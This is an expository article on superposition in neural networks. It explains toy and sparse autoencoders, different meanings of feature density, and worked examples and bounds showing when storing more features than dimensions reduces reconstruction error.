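# How dense and curved representations limit the superposition account of neural networks

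## What superposition is and why it assumes sparse features

Superposition is a way for a neural network to store features along overlapping directions so that later computation can still read each feature's value. It matters most when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain what a trained network does by analyzing its internal computations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave the idea its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained very small networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored more features than they had dimensions once the features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs.

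Much of what a language model must represent does not look sparse. Every word has a position in its sentence, and most text in a typical training set is English. Some properties nearly always occur together, and others, such as dates and quantities, take a continuous range of values. Researchers disagree about how far the superposition account applies to such cases, and their disagreement is hard to follow without precise definitions of a few terms.

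### Activations, features and directions

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. Such a list is an activation vector, or activation for short, and the number of entries in it is the width, written m. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector forward for each token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's update as

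new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, so a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". No sharper definition commands agreement; Elhage and colleagues considered three and committed themselves to none. The linear representation hypothesis concerns the format in which features appear. It holds that an activation h is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

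h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

Here d is the number of features, fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input, and wᵢ is the direction of that feature, a fixed vector of m numbers. Only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. Finding a feature's value from raw text, such as whether the text is French, may take any amount of nonlinear computation.

A small example shows what happens when d exceeds m. Suppose the width is 2 and there are three features, "French" along (1, 0), "computer code" along (−0.5, 0.87), and "quoted speech" along (−0.5, −0.87). These directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. A passage that is strongly French, with value 2, and contains no code or quotation has the activation (2, 0). The simplest way to read a feature is to take the inner product of its direction with the activation, multiplying matching entries and adding the results.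 This gives 2 for French, which is correct, and −1 for each of the others, which should be 0. These errors are called interference, and they occur because an active feature contributes to the readout of features whose directions overlap with its own. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them.

The evidence for the linear format is considerable but partial. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. It lists many cases that support the weak form, including a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge that made the model more likely to write about the bridge when researchers amplified it. It also lists circles, spirals and concentric arrangements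 as evidence against the strong form. Whether a representation appears linear can also depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear classifiers reading the activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

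### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted middle layer. The one that Elhage and colleagues used takes a list f of d feature values and compresses it to m numbers:

h = Wf.

It then tries to recover the list:

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

W is a table of numbers with m rows and d columns, and its columns are the feature directions. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature back along the same direction it used to store it. The bias b adds a constant to each readout, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared difference between f and f̂ small, with more weight on features the experimenter marked as important. In the data, each feature is nonzero with probability p, called the activation probability, and its nonzero values are random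 numbers between 0 and 1.

Written out for one feature, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, do, the reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ ).

The term ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ is the signal, the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference, and each of its terms multiplies an overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, fixed by training, by a value fⱼ that changes with the input. A term vanishes when fⱼ is zero, however much the two directions overlap, which is why the account assumes sparse features.

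In the example with three arrows, the purely French passage gave readouts of 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, leaving 2, 0 and 0, so recovery is perfect. If the passage also contains some code, with value 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. French now reads 1.5 instead of 2, and code reads 0 instead of 1. If all three features have the same value, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a passage with none of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to point out that no decoder can then tell the two inputs apart.

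ReLU by itself removes only negative interference. If five directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, each overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31, so one feature with value 1 makes both neighbours read 0.31. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours down to zero, but it also reduces the true signal to 0.69. The networks trained by Elhage and colleagues compensated with longer directions. This correction is exact for only one nonzero value. If the lengths are such that 1 reads back as 1, a true value of 0.5 reads back as about 0.28. The error is tolerable when a network only has to detect whether a feature is present, but it distorts graded quantities.

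The simplest illustration of how much sparsity helps is two features in one dimension, a case Shi and colleagues work out in full. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the two lie in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h is read as the first feature and the negative part as the second. This goes wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², and the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing 0 for the other gives an error of p. When p is 1%, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of fifty. When p is one half, the two errors are equal, so sharing no longer helps.

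The same example shows that the decoder matters as much as the data. The ReLU readout explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 99% when p is 0.01, 75% when p is 0.2, and none when p is 0.5. The best purely linear readout explains half at every p, so it does better than the ReLU readout when p is above 1/3. The calculation also assumes that the two features are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance of a collision would be p rather than p², and this arrangement would lose both features whenever they appeared.

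In a wider layer, each feature can overlap slightly with many others instead of heavily with a few. For random directions of length 1 in a layer of width m, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/m, so k other features with value 1 produce interference of typical size √(k/m). With a width of 1,000, ten active features produce interference of about 0.1, which a modest bias can remove. With 250 active features, the interference is about 0.5, half the size of the signal.

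Prieto and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other in the set, and if a single decoder recovers every feature to within a stated tolerance. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, but a decoder may not be able to recover the features' values. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

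### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the toy model the experimenter knows the features, because the experimenter made them. In a language model nobody has the list f or the table W, only the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to estimate both. It reverses the shape of the toy model, expanding an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilding the activation from that list. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained, the two steps are

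z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

Each entry of z is the activity of one latent, a unit in the SAE's dictionary, and the matching column of W_d is that latent's direction. W_e is the encoder's weight matrix, and b_d and b_e are biases. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways, and the penalty favours sparse ones. The columns of W_d usually have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without making z sparser. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries of z.

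Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with between 512 and 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. They kept the encoder simple because a stronger search method might extract features that the network, whose layers are about as simple as the encoder, could never access.

According to Shi and colleagues, sparse dictionary methods assume that features are linear, one-dimensional, confined to one layer, sparse and identifiable. Linearity and one-dimensionality are separate assumptions, though the early papers did not distinguish them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reserve "linear" for representations in which features combine by addition and a longer vector means a more intense feature. A circle of directions for the days of the week can meet both requirements, yet no single direction describes it. Sparse autoencoder work usually also assumes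 that feature values are non-negative, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs at least two latents.

Identifiability means that only one set of features fits the data, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two features always co-occur, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The sparsity penalty favours merging them. If both have value 1 and their directions are at right angles, two latents reconstruct the activation with a penalty of 2, while one latent pointing along the diagonal does so with a penalty of 1.41. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even when the dictionary is fixed, it may approximate the data well without determining which latents should be active. In practice, Barez and colleagues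 report that often fewer than half of the latents reappear when the same SAE is trained again from a different random start.

### Four things called "dense"

The superposition account depends heavily on features being sparse, so it matters what "dense" means. Writers on the subject use the word to mean at least four different things.

A feature is dense when it is nonzero on a large share p of inputs. A feature for "this text is in English" would be dense in most training data.

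An input is dense when k, the number of active (nonzero) features on it, is large. The average k is the sum of all the features' activation probabilities, so it can be large even when every feature is sparse. For example, if a million features are each active on one input in a thousand, the average input activates a thousand of them. Conversely, ten features that are each active on half of the inputs add only five to the average.

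A variable can also be dense because it has no "off" state. The position of a token in a document, for example, always has a value, and zero is just one of the possible values. One can treat such a variable as a single feature with p near 1, or divide its range into short intervals and treat each interval as a separate sparse feature. Both descriptions fit the same activations, and much of the argument over curved representations is about which one reflects what the network does.

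Finally, an activation vector is dense when most of its entries are nonzero. This depends on the choice of coordinates and is not evidence for or against superposition. For example, suppose two features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). When only the first is active, the activation is (1, 0), and the second neuron is zero. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the first feature alone gives (0.71, 0.71). Both neurons are now nonzero, and each responds to both features. But the two directions are still orthogonal, so projecting the activation onto them gives exactly 1 and 0, with no interference, and there are still no more features than dimensions. In the residual stream, no operation singles out individual coordinates, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with them.

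Superposition was proposed to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The rotation shows that such neurons can exist without superposition, and Bricken and colleagues give another way this can happen. Suppose a single on/off neuron must help predict the next token when exactly one of four equally likely features is present, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, although no directions overlap.

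Olah (2023) uses "dense" in two opposite ways in *Distributed Representations*. One use describes a code in which four on/off neurons, with their sixteen possible patterns, represent every coloured shape in a small set. Olah counts this as maximal superposition. It works only because one object appears at a time, so the items it stores, such as "red circle", are as sparse as they can be. The other use describes features that commonly occur in combination, and Olah says a network can represent only one such feature per neuron.

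### Four views of what networks represent

Researchers can accept all of these definitions and still disagree about what the activations of a language model are like.

- Sparse directions suffice: on this view, which grew out of the work of Elhage and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, a long enough list of rarely active directions would account for nearly everything a model represents.
- Features are linear but correlated and often dense: Prieto and colleagues argue that directions then overlap according to which features occur together, so that interference can help to reconstruct a feature instead of corrupting it.
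- Features are curved: Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular representations in language models and changed a model's answers predictably by moving its hidden state around the circle.
- Representations are composed: a network builds "red circle" out of a colour and a shape instead of drawing it from a list, and the more freely such parts combine, the less room is left for superposition.

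## What toy models do as features become denser

Overlapping directions add little reconstruction error when features are rarely active and a lot when they are often active, so there should be some activation probability p above which sharing dimensions is no longer worthwhile. Researchers can calculate this point in a toy model because every feature is known and the reconstruction error follows from simple probabilities. The cut-off ranges from about 0.2 to 0.6 depending on the model, and with a good enough decoder there may be none.

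### Two features in one dimension

In the earlier example, two independent on/off features are stored along +1 and −1 in a single dimension, so h = f₁ − f₂. This model has only four possible inputs.

| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

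Only the last row contributes to the loss from sharing, which is therefore 2p². When p is below 1/2, this is less than the loss from storing f₁ alone and guessing 0 for f₂. But 0 is a poor guess for a feature that is often on, and Shi and colleagues point out that guessing the mean does better. The loss is then the variance, p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.4, the loss is 0.32 for sharing, 0.40 for guessing 0, and 0.24 for guessing the mean. Comparing sharing with guessing the mean is fairer because the toy autoencoder has a bias that can supply the mean.

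The result also depends on the decoder. The best linear readout of this code, f̂₁ = p + h/2 and f̂₂ = p − h/2, has a total error of p(1 − p), the same as storing one feature and guessing the mean of the other. A linear readout of a single number can recover only one feature's worth of variance, whether that variance comes from one feature or is split between two.

The best possible decoder does better than both. If h is 1 or −1, it knows the input. If h is 0, the features are either both off or both on, and the probability that they are both on is

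q = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Under squared error the best guess for each feature is then q, and the total error works out as

2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Dividing this by p(1 − p), the error without sharing, gives 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²). The numerator is the probability that the two features differ, and the denominator is the probability that they agree. The ratio is 1 at p = 1/2 and smaller everywhere else, so the advantage of sharing disappears at p = 1/2 and returns as p rises further. The table shows the share of each feature's variance that each readout explains (R²).

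| p | ReLU, no bias | Best linear readout | Best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −8 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The advantage returns because when a feature is nearly always on, its absence is sparse. If 90% of texts are in English, "not in English" is a feature with p = 0.1. The code does not need to change, since f₁ − f₂ equals (1 − f₂) − (1 − f₁), the difference between the two absences. A feature is hard to store in this way because it is unpredictable, and an on/off feature is least predictable at p = 1/2.

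A ReLU can exploit this only when p is below 1/2. In that range, a ReLU with a bias of q and directions shortened to a squared length of 1 − q matches the best possible decoder. At p = 0.4, the bias is 0.31 and the readout of f₁ is ReLU(0.69h + 0.31), which gives 1, 0.31 and 0 for the three values of h. When p is above 1/2, the ideal readout rises steeply between h = −1 and h = 0 and then more gently. A single ReLU is flat first and rises later, so it can do no better than the linear readout. A network with another layer could build the required shape from two ReLUs.

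The "best possible decoder" here is the best for the code +1 and −1. If both features pointed the same way with lengths 1 and 2, the four inputs would give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a lookup table could recover both features at any p. But the readout of f₁ would have to go 0, 1, 0, 1 as h increased, which no single ReLU can do. Density therefore limits what a simple readout can recover from overlapping directions, which is different from limiting how much information one dimension can hold.

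### Three features in a plane

The three directions set 120 degrees apart give a slightly richer case. The ReLU readout is exact when only one feature is active. With two active, each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1, for a squared error of 0.5. With all three active, the directions cancel, every feature reads zero, and the error is 3. For independent on/off features, the expected error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p).

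The triangle has two obvious alternatives. Two features could share one dimension as an opposite pair while the third has the other dimension to itself, which gives a loss of 2p². Or two features could have a dimension each while the bias supplies the mean of the third, which gives a loss of p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0165 for the triangle, 0.02 for the pair and 0.09 for the dropped feature. All three losses rise with p until they meet at p = 1/3, where each is 2/9. Above that, dropping a feature gives the lowest loss.

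This cut-off also depends on the readout. Only two of the eight inputs, all three features on and all three off, give the same activation; the other six each give a different one. A decoder that could distinguish those six would have an error of 0.19 at p = 1/2, compared with 0.25 for either alternative. So the break-even at one half is specific to the two-feature case. With three features in the plane, sharing can still reduce error when each feature is on half the time, provided that later layers can decode the activations.

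### What trained networks do

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to see which arrangements emerged, whereas the calculations above compare arrangements chosen by hand. In their first sweep, the networks had 5 dimensions to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was nonzero on every input, the network gave the five most important features orthogonal directions and dropped the other fifteen, replacing each with its mean. A linear model does the same at any sparsity.

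As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in antipodal pairs (two features in exactly opposite directions), while the most important ones still had their own. At high sparsity every feature overlapped with others, and some of the overlaps were positive. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. With five features in two dimensions, the network represented two features when they were dense, four in two antipodal pairs when each was active 20% of the time, and all five in a pentagon when each was active 10% of the time.

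Elhage and colleagues explain this order by splitting the loss according to how many features are active at once. With 20 features, 98% of inputs have at most one active feature at p = 0.01, compared with 39% at p = 0.1 and less than 1% at p = 0.3. When only one feature is active, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss because the ReLU removes it. An antipodal pair has no positive overlap, so it causes errors only when both of its features are active. A pentagon also has positive overlaps. Suppressing them requires a negative bias, which distorts the values of active features. A pentagon is therefore useful only when features are so rare that inputs with several active at once contribute little to the loss.

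Later experiments show a similar pattern. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained networks with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. The networks dropped most features when each was active on 30% of inputs or more, and represented all of them at 2% or less. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that with more features per dimension, superposition dominated at lower sparsity. It also found that insufficient training can look like superposition. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, where no overlap is needed, 82% of features appeared to be in superposition when each was active with probability 0.01, because very sparse features provide few examples to learn from.

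A network can fail to represent a feature even when the feature is sparse. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) used 10,000 equally important features, each active with probability p = 0.5%, so about 50 were active on each input. Narrow networks gave some features vectors of substantial length and the rest vectors close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks represented more of the features, and eventually all of them. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so a network can use superposition and still drop features. The width needed to represent every feature depends on how many are active at once as well as on p.

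In all of these experiments, every feature had the same p. When densities differ, denser features tend to take priority. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of five features, each active 5% of the time, and changed the p of just one. When they made it more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and put the remaining four into two antipodal pairs. Guo and colleagues used thousands of features whose frequencies followed a power law, and also found that the more frequent ones were more likely to be represented. A dense feature among sparse ones therefore usually stays represented and takes up more of the available space, because leaving it out would cause errors on many inputs.

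In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove an upper bound on how much superposition can gain at feature density p. They study a close relative of the toy model that has no bias, uses feature values symmetric around zero, and replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as t³. They measure how much error a network removes compared with one that always outputs zero. A network of width m with no overlapping directions removes an amount proportional to pm, and for well-behaved value distributions, no arrangement removes more than a constant times m. Superposition can therefore improve on separate directions by a factor of at most about 1/p, which may be large at p = 0.001 but is small at p = 0.5.

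Their bounds are tight only for very sparse features. With the cubic activation, this means the probability p that a feature is active must be below about 1/m³, where m is the width, or one in a thousand for a width of 10. In that range, superposition improves on separate directions by a factor of about m². At higher densities their upper and lower bounds differ. Simulations with 6,000 features did not settle which bound is closer to the truth, and the question remains open.

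### Phase diagrams and the "confused feature" regime

Whether a feature gets a dimension depends on its importance as well as its density. To separate the two effects, Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features in one dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied that of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied p for both from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks and recorded whether the second feature was missing, shared the dimension or had it to itself. The result is a phase diagram, a map with a region for each outcome.

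For on/off features the borders are simple to calculate. If the second feature has importance I, sharing costs (1 + I)p², while dropping the less important feature and guessing 0 costs p times the smaller of 1 and I. Sharing therefore wins when

p < min(1, I) / (1 + I).

Sharing a dimension is best only when the density p is below 1/2 if the two features are equally important, or below 0.09 if one is ten times as important as the other. As features become sparser, sharing is best over a wider range of relative importance. Elhage and colleagues mapped the same comparison for their own data, in which active features take values between 0 and 1. They describe the borders on the map as a first-order phase change, meaning that the best arrangement switches abruptly from one form to another. They drew a similar map for three features in two dimensions. Its theoretical version left out arrangements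 in which all three features overlap, so it omits the triangle, which is the best arrangement for on/off features below p = 1/3.

In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without a bias and found a solution the original analysis had missed. When both features are important and not very sparse, the best solution can be to give them nearly the same direction, with both weights close to 1/√2. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. The network represents roughly the total of the two features but not how much each contributes. Such merging was already known for correlated features, but here the features are independent.

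The on/off case shows why this happens. With both weights at 1/√2, the model reconstructs each feature as (f₁ + f₂)/2. This is correct when the features agree and gives 0.5 for both when they differ, so the total error is p(1 − p). That is lower than the antipodal pair's error of 2p² whenever p is above 1/3. It is also lower than the error from giving one feature the whole dimension, which is p when there is no bias to supply a mean. The merged code's geometry provides good guesses without a bias. Adding a bias to the network removes this advantage. At p = 1/2 and above, with equal importance, the antipodal, merged and dedicated codes all have a minimum error of p(1 − p).

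When features are dense, training may not favor directions that align with individual features. Elhage and colleagues found that networks trained on dense, equally important features learned arbitrary directions. In their first sweep, the top five features had orthogonal directions because those features differed in importance. When features are dense and equally important, a researcher looking for one direction per feature might find orthogonal directions that correspond to no single feature.

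### Feature capacity

To describe how features divide up the available dimensions, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where the sum includes j = i. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". It equals 1 when a feature's direction is orthogonal to all the others and falls as overlaps increase, and a feature with no direction counts as 0. The capacities of all the features add up to at most m, so one can think of Cᵢ as the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies. Each member of an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/2. In the triangle, each feature overlaps with two others by −0.5, which gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. In the pentagon it is 2/5.

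When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered at fractions such as 1/2 and 2/3 instead of varying smoothly with sparsity. The average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity levels, because antipodal pairs worked well throughout that range. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) partly explains the clustering by proving that if the capacities add up to the full width, the features must fall into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, with the directions in each group spread evenly. For example, a triangle and an antipodal pair fill three dimensions exactly, since 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, and the two groups don't interfere with each other.

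Capacity depends only on the feature directions, not on how often the features are active. The triangle has a capacity of 2/3 per feature both at p = 0.01, where its readout is almost perfect, and at p = 0.9, where its readout is nearly useless.

### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues connected capacity to density by studying a model in which the best allocation can be calculated exactly. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is then

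(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩².

The first sum is the error from giving features the wrong strength, and the second is the penalty for interference. The factor κ is the kurtosis, which for variables with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power. It is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher for a variable that is usually near its mean but occasionally far from it, such as a sparse feature. A high kurtosis puts more weight on representing each feature correctly, relative to avoiding interference.

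What matters for superposition is whether additional capacity has diminishing returns. Once the length of a feature's direction has been optimised, the benefit of a little more capacity is proportional to the square of

(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2).

If κ is above 3, the marginal benefit of capacity falls as Cᵢ grows, so spreading capacity over many features is efficient. If κ is below 3, the marginal benefit rises as Cᵢ grows, so the m most important features each get a whole dimension and the rest get nothing. If κ is exactly 3 and all features are equally important, any division that uses the full capacity is equally good.

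An on/off feature that is on with probability p, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. This is about 98 at p = 0.01, 8.1 at p = 0.1, and 1 at p = 1/2. It exceeds 3 when p(1 − p) is less than 1/6, or when p is below about 0.21 or above about 0.79. The upper range exists because, as in the two-feature example, a feature that is rarely off has sparse absences.

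However, the model is an odd fit for on/off features. At p = 1/2, the scaled feature is either +1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and a constant output gives zero loss. The kurtosis result holds for summing squares, but it does not carry over directly to storing features and reading them back.

### Why the thresholds differ

The table compares the cut-offs for equally important, independent features. All but the quadratic-model rows concern two features in one dimension.

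| Model and feature values | Alternative to sharing | Sharing is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair, ReLU without bias, on/off values | Guess 0 for the dropped feature | p < 0.50 |
| Antipodal pair, ReLU without bias, on/off values | Guess its mean | p < 0.33 |
| Antipodal pair, ReLU without bias, values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Guess its mean | p < 0.57 |
| Antipodal pair, best possible decoder, on/off values | Guess its mean | p ≠ 0.50 |
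| Quadratic model, on/off values | Give whole dimensions to some features | p < 0.21 or p > 0.79 |
| Quadratic model, values spread evenly on both sides of 0 | Give whole dimensions to some features | p < 0.60 |

Some of these differences come from the distribution of values. When two graded features in an antipodal pair are active together, each readout is off by only the smaller of the two values, whereas two on/off features cancel completely. Graded features can therefore be active more often before sharing a dimension stops helping. The third row follows from comparing an error of p²/3 with a variance of p/3 − p²/4.

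Much of the remaining difference between the two models comes from the task and the readout. The autoencoder has to recover every feature separately, while the quadratic model has to produce only one number. Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network with three activation functions and found that the size and shape of the superposition region changed. Capacities stayed close to 1/2 over a large area of the map in the autoencoder, but changed smoothly between 0 and 1 in their quadratic model. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder sometimes kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, which never happened in the quadratic model.

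The two models disagree even about very sparse features. In the quadratic model, equally important features with a kurtosis above 3 should all receive the same capacity. The features in the experiment by Guo and colleagues had a kurtosis far above 3, yet the narrow autoencoders represented some and dropped the rest. Even among toy models, no single number such as p or κ determines what a network does with its features.

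Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the spread of thresholds supports their caution. A language model learns to predict the next token, so it needs a feature's value only as accurately as that prediction requires. It may tolerate errors that the toy loss penalises, or correct them in a later layer. Its features are also far from independent, and correlation changes which directions are best. Nobody has a complete list of its features, so nobody knows their activation probabilities. Even for a single known property, the activation probability p depends on how the property is described. "In English" and "not in English" carry the same information but have very different densities.

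A language model also has far more dimensions than these toy models, and its features probably vary widely in density. If the residual stream has 4,000 dimensions and 100 features are active on half of all inputs, each of those 100 could have its own dimension, leaving 3,900 for sparser features to share. A few dense features would therefore be compatible with extensive superposition. Thousands of dense, independent features would be much harder to fit, and experiments on toy models can't show which case applies to a real model.

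## Reading and computing features when many are active at once

The interference on a particular input depends on k, the number of active features, which can be large even when each feature has a small probability p of being active.

### Typical interference

The earlier estimate of typical interference, √(k/m) for k active features with value 1 and random directions of length 1, follows from the size of a single overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. In coordinates where wᵢ lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first entry of wⱼ. The squares of the m entries of wⱼ add up to 1, and they have the same average because the direction is random, so each averages 1/m. Overlaps are positive as often as negative and partly cancel, so the average square of the sum of k overlaps is k/m.

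*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate. The table applies it to a layer of width 4,096 with a million features. The last two columns count the mistakes a later layer would make if it treated a feature as active whenever the readout exceeded 0.5, assuming the interference is normally distributed.

| Active count k | Average p | Typical interference | Inactive features read as active | Active features read as inactive |
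|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.004% | 0.10 | 0.2 | almost none |
| 400 | 0.04% | 0.31 | 55,000 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.70 | 237,000 | 470 |

Simple thresholding works on most inputs when 40 features are active, but with 400 active it produces 55,000 false positives. Raising the threshold does not help much, because reducing the false positives to about one per input would require a threshold near 1.5, and about 94% of the active features would fall below that.

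The threshold is necessary even when k is 40, because interference of 0.1 affects all million readouts, while only 40 of those features have a signal of 1. Shi and colleagues show that if features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear readout explains on average at most m/d of their variance. This limit is one half for two features in one dimension and 0.4% in this example.

Dense features contribute less to the problem than a simple count suggests, because a bias can subtract the average interference. The squared interference that remains from an independent on/off feature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the feature is active. A feature active on 99% of inputs adds almost nothing, while one active on half of them adds the most. The contribution also grows with the square of the feature's value, so a feature with value 3 contributes as much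 as nine features with value 1. This estimate assumes random directions, but training can produce directions that reduce interference between features that often occur together.

### What one linear readout can guarantee

Interference is typically small because overlaps of opposite sign cancel. For some combinations of active features, however, all the overlaps have the same sign, so k overlaps of size 1/√m add up to k/√m instead of √(k/m). Keeping this worst case below a fixed tolerance requires a width m proportional to k².

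Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turn this into nearly matching upper and lower bounds. They distinguish linear representation, in which the activation is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a fixed linear readout recovers the features. They require the readout of every feature to be within ε of its true value on every input with at most k active features and all feature values between −1 and 1.

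The upper bound comes from choosing directions whose pairwise overlaps are all smaller than ε/k, so that k active features never produce an error larger than ε. Random directions satisfy this with high probability once the width is of order k² log d / ε². With k fixed, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because the readout directions need not be the same as the feature directions. Garg and colleagues arrange the overlaps between readout directions and feature directions in a table with d rows and d columns, whose rank is at most m. A known theorem implies that a table with ones on its diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes noticeably. A result from graph theory then implies that some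 feature has at least 2k such interferers. At least k of these push its readout in the same direction, and an input that activates those k breaks the guarantee. The required width is at least of order

(k² / log k) · log(d/k),

provided that ε is larger than √5 · k^1.5 / √d. With a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, this condition holds for k up to about 36.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not help much. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for the easier task of deciding whether each on/off feature is active. This is compatible with the large benefit of a ReLU in the toy models, where the loss was averaged over inputs and rare failures added little to it. In Garg and colleagues' setting, the readout must work for every combination of features.

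A trained network probably does not need to handle every combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of k active features and asks how likely random directions are to work for that set. Without noise, every feature's error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is at least

(2k/ε²) · ln(2d/δ).

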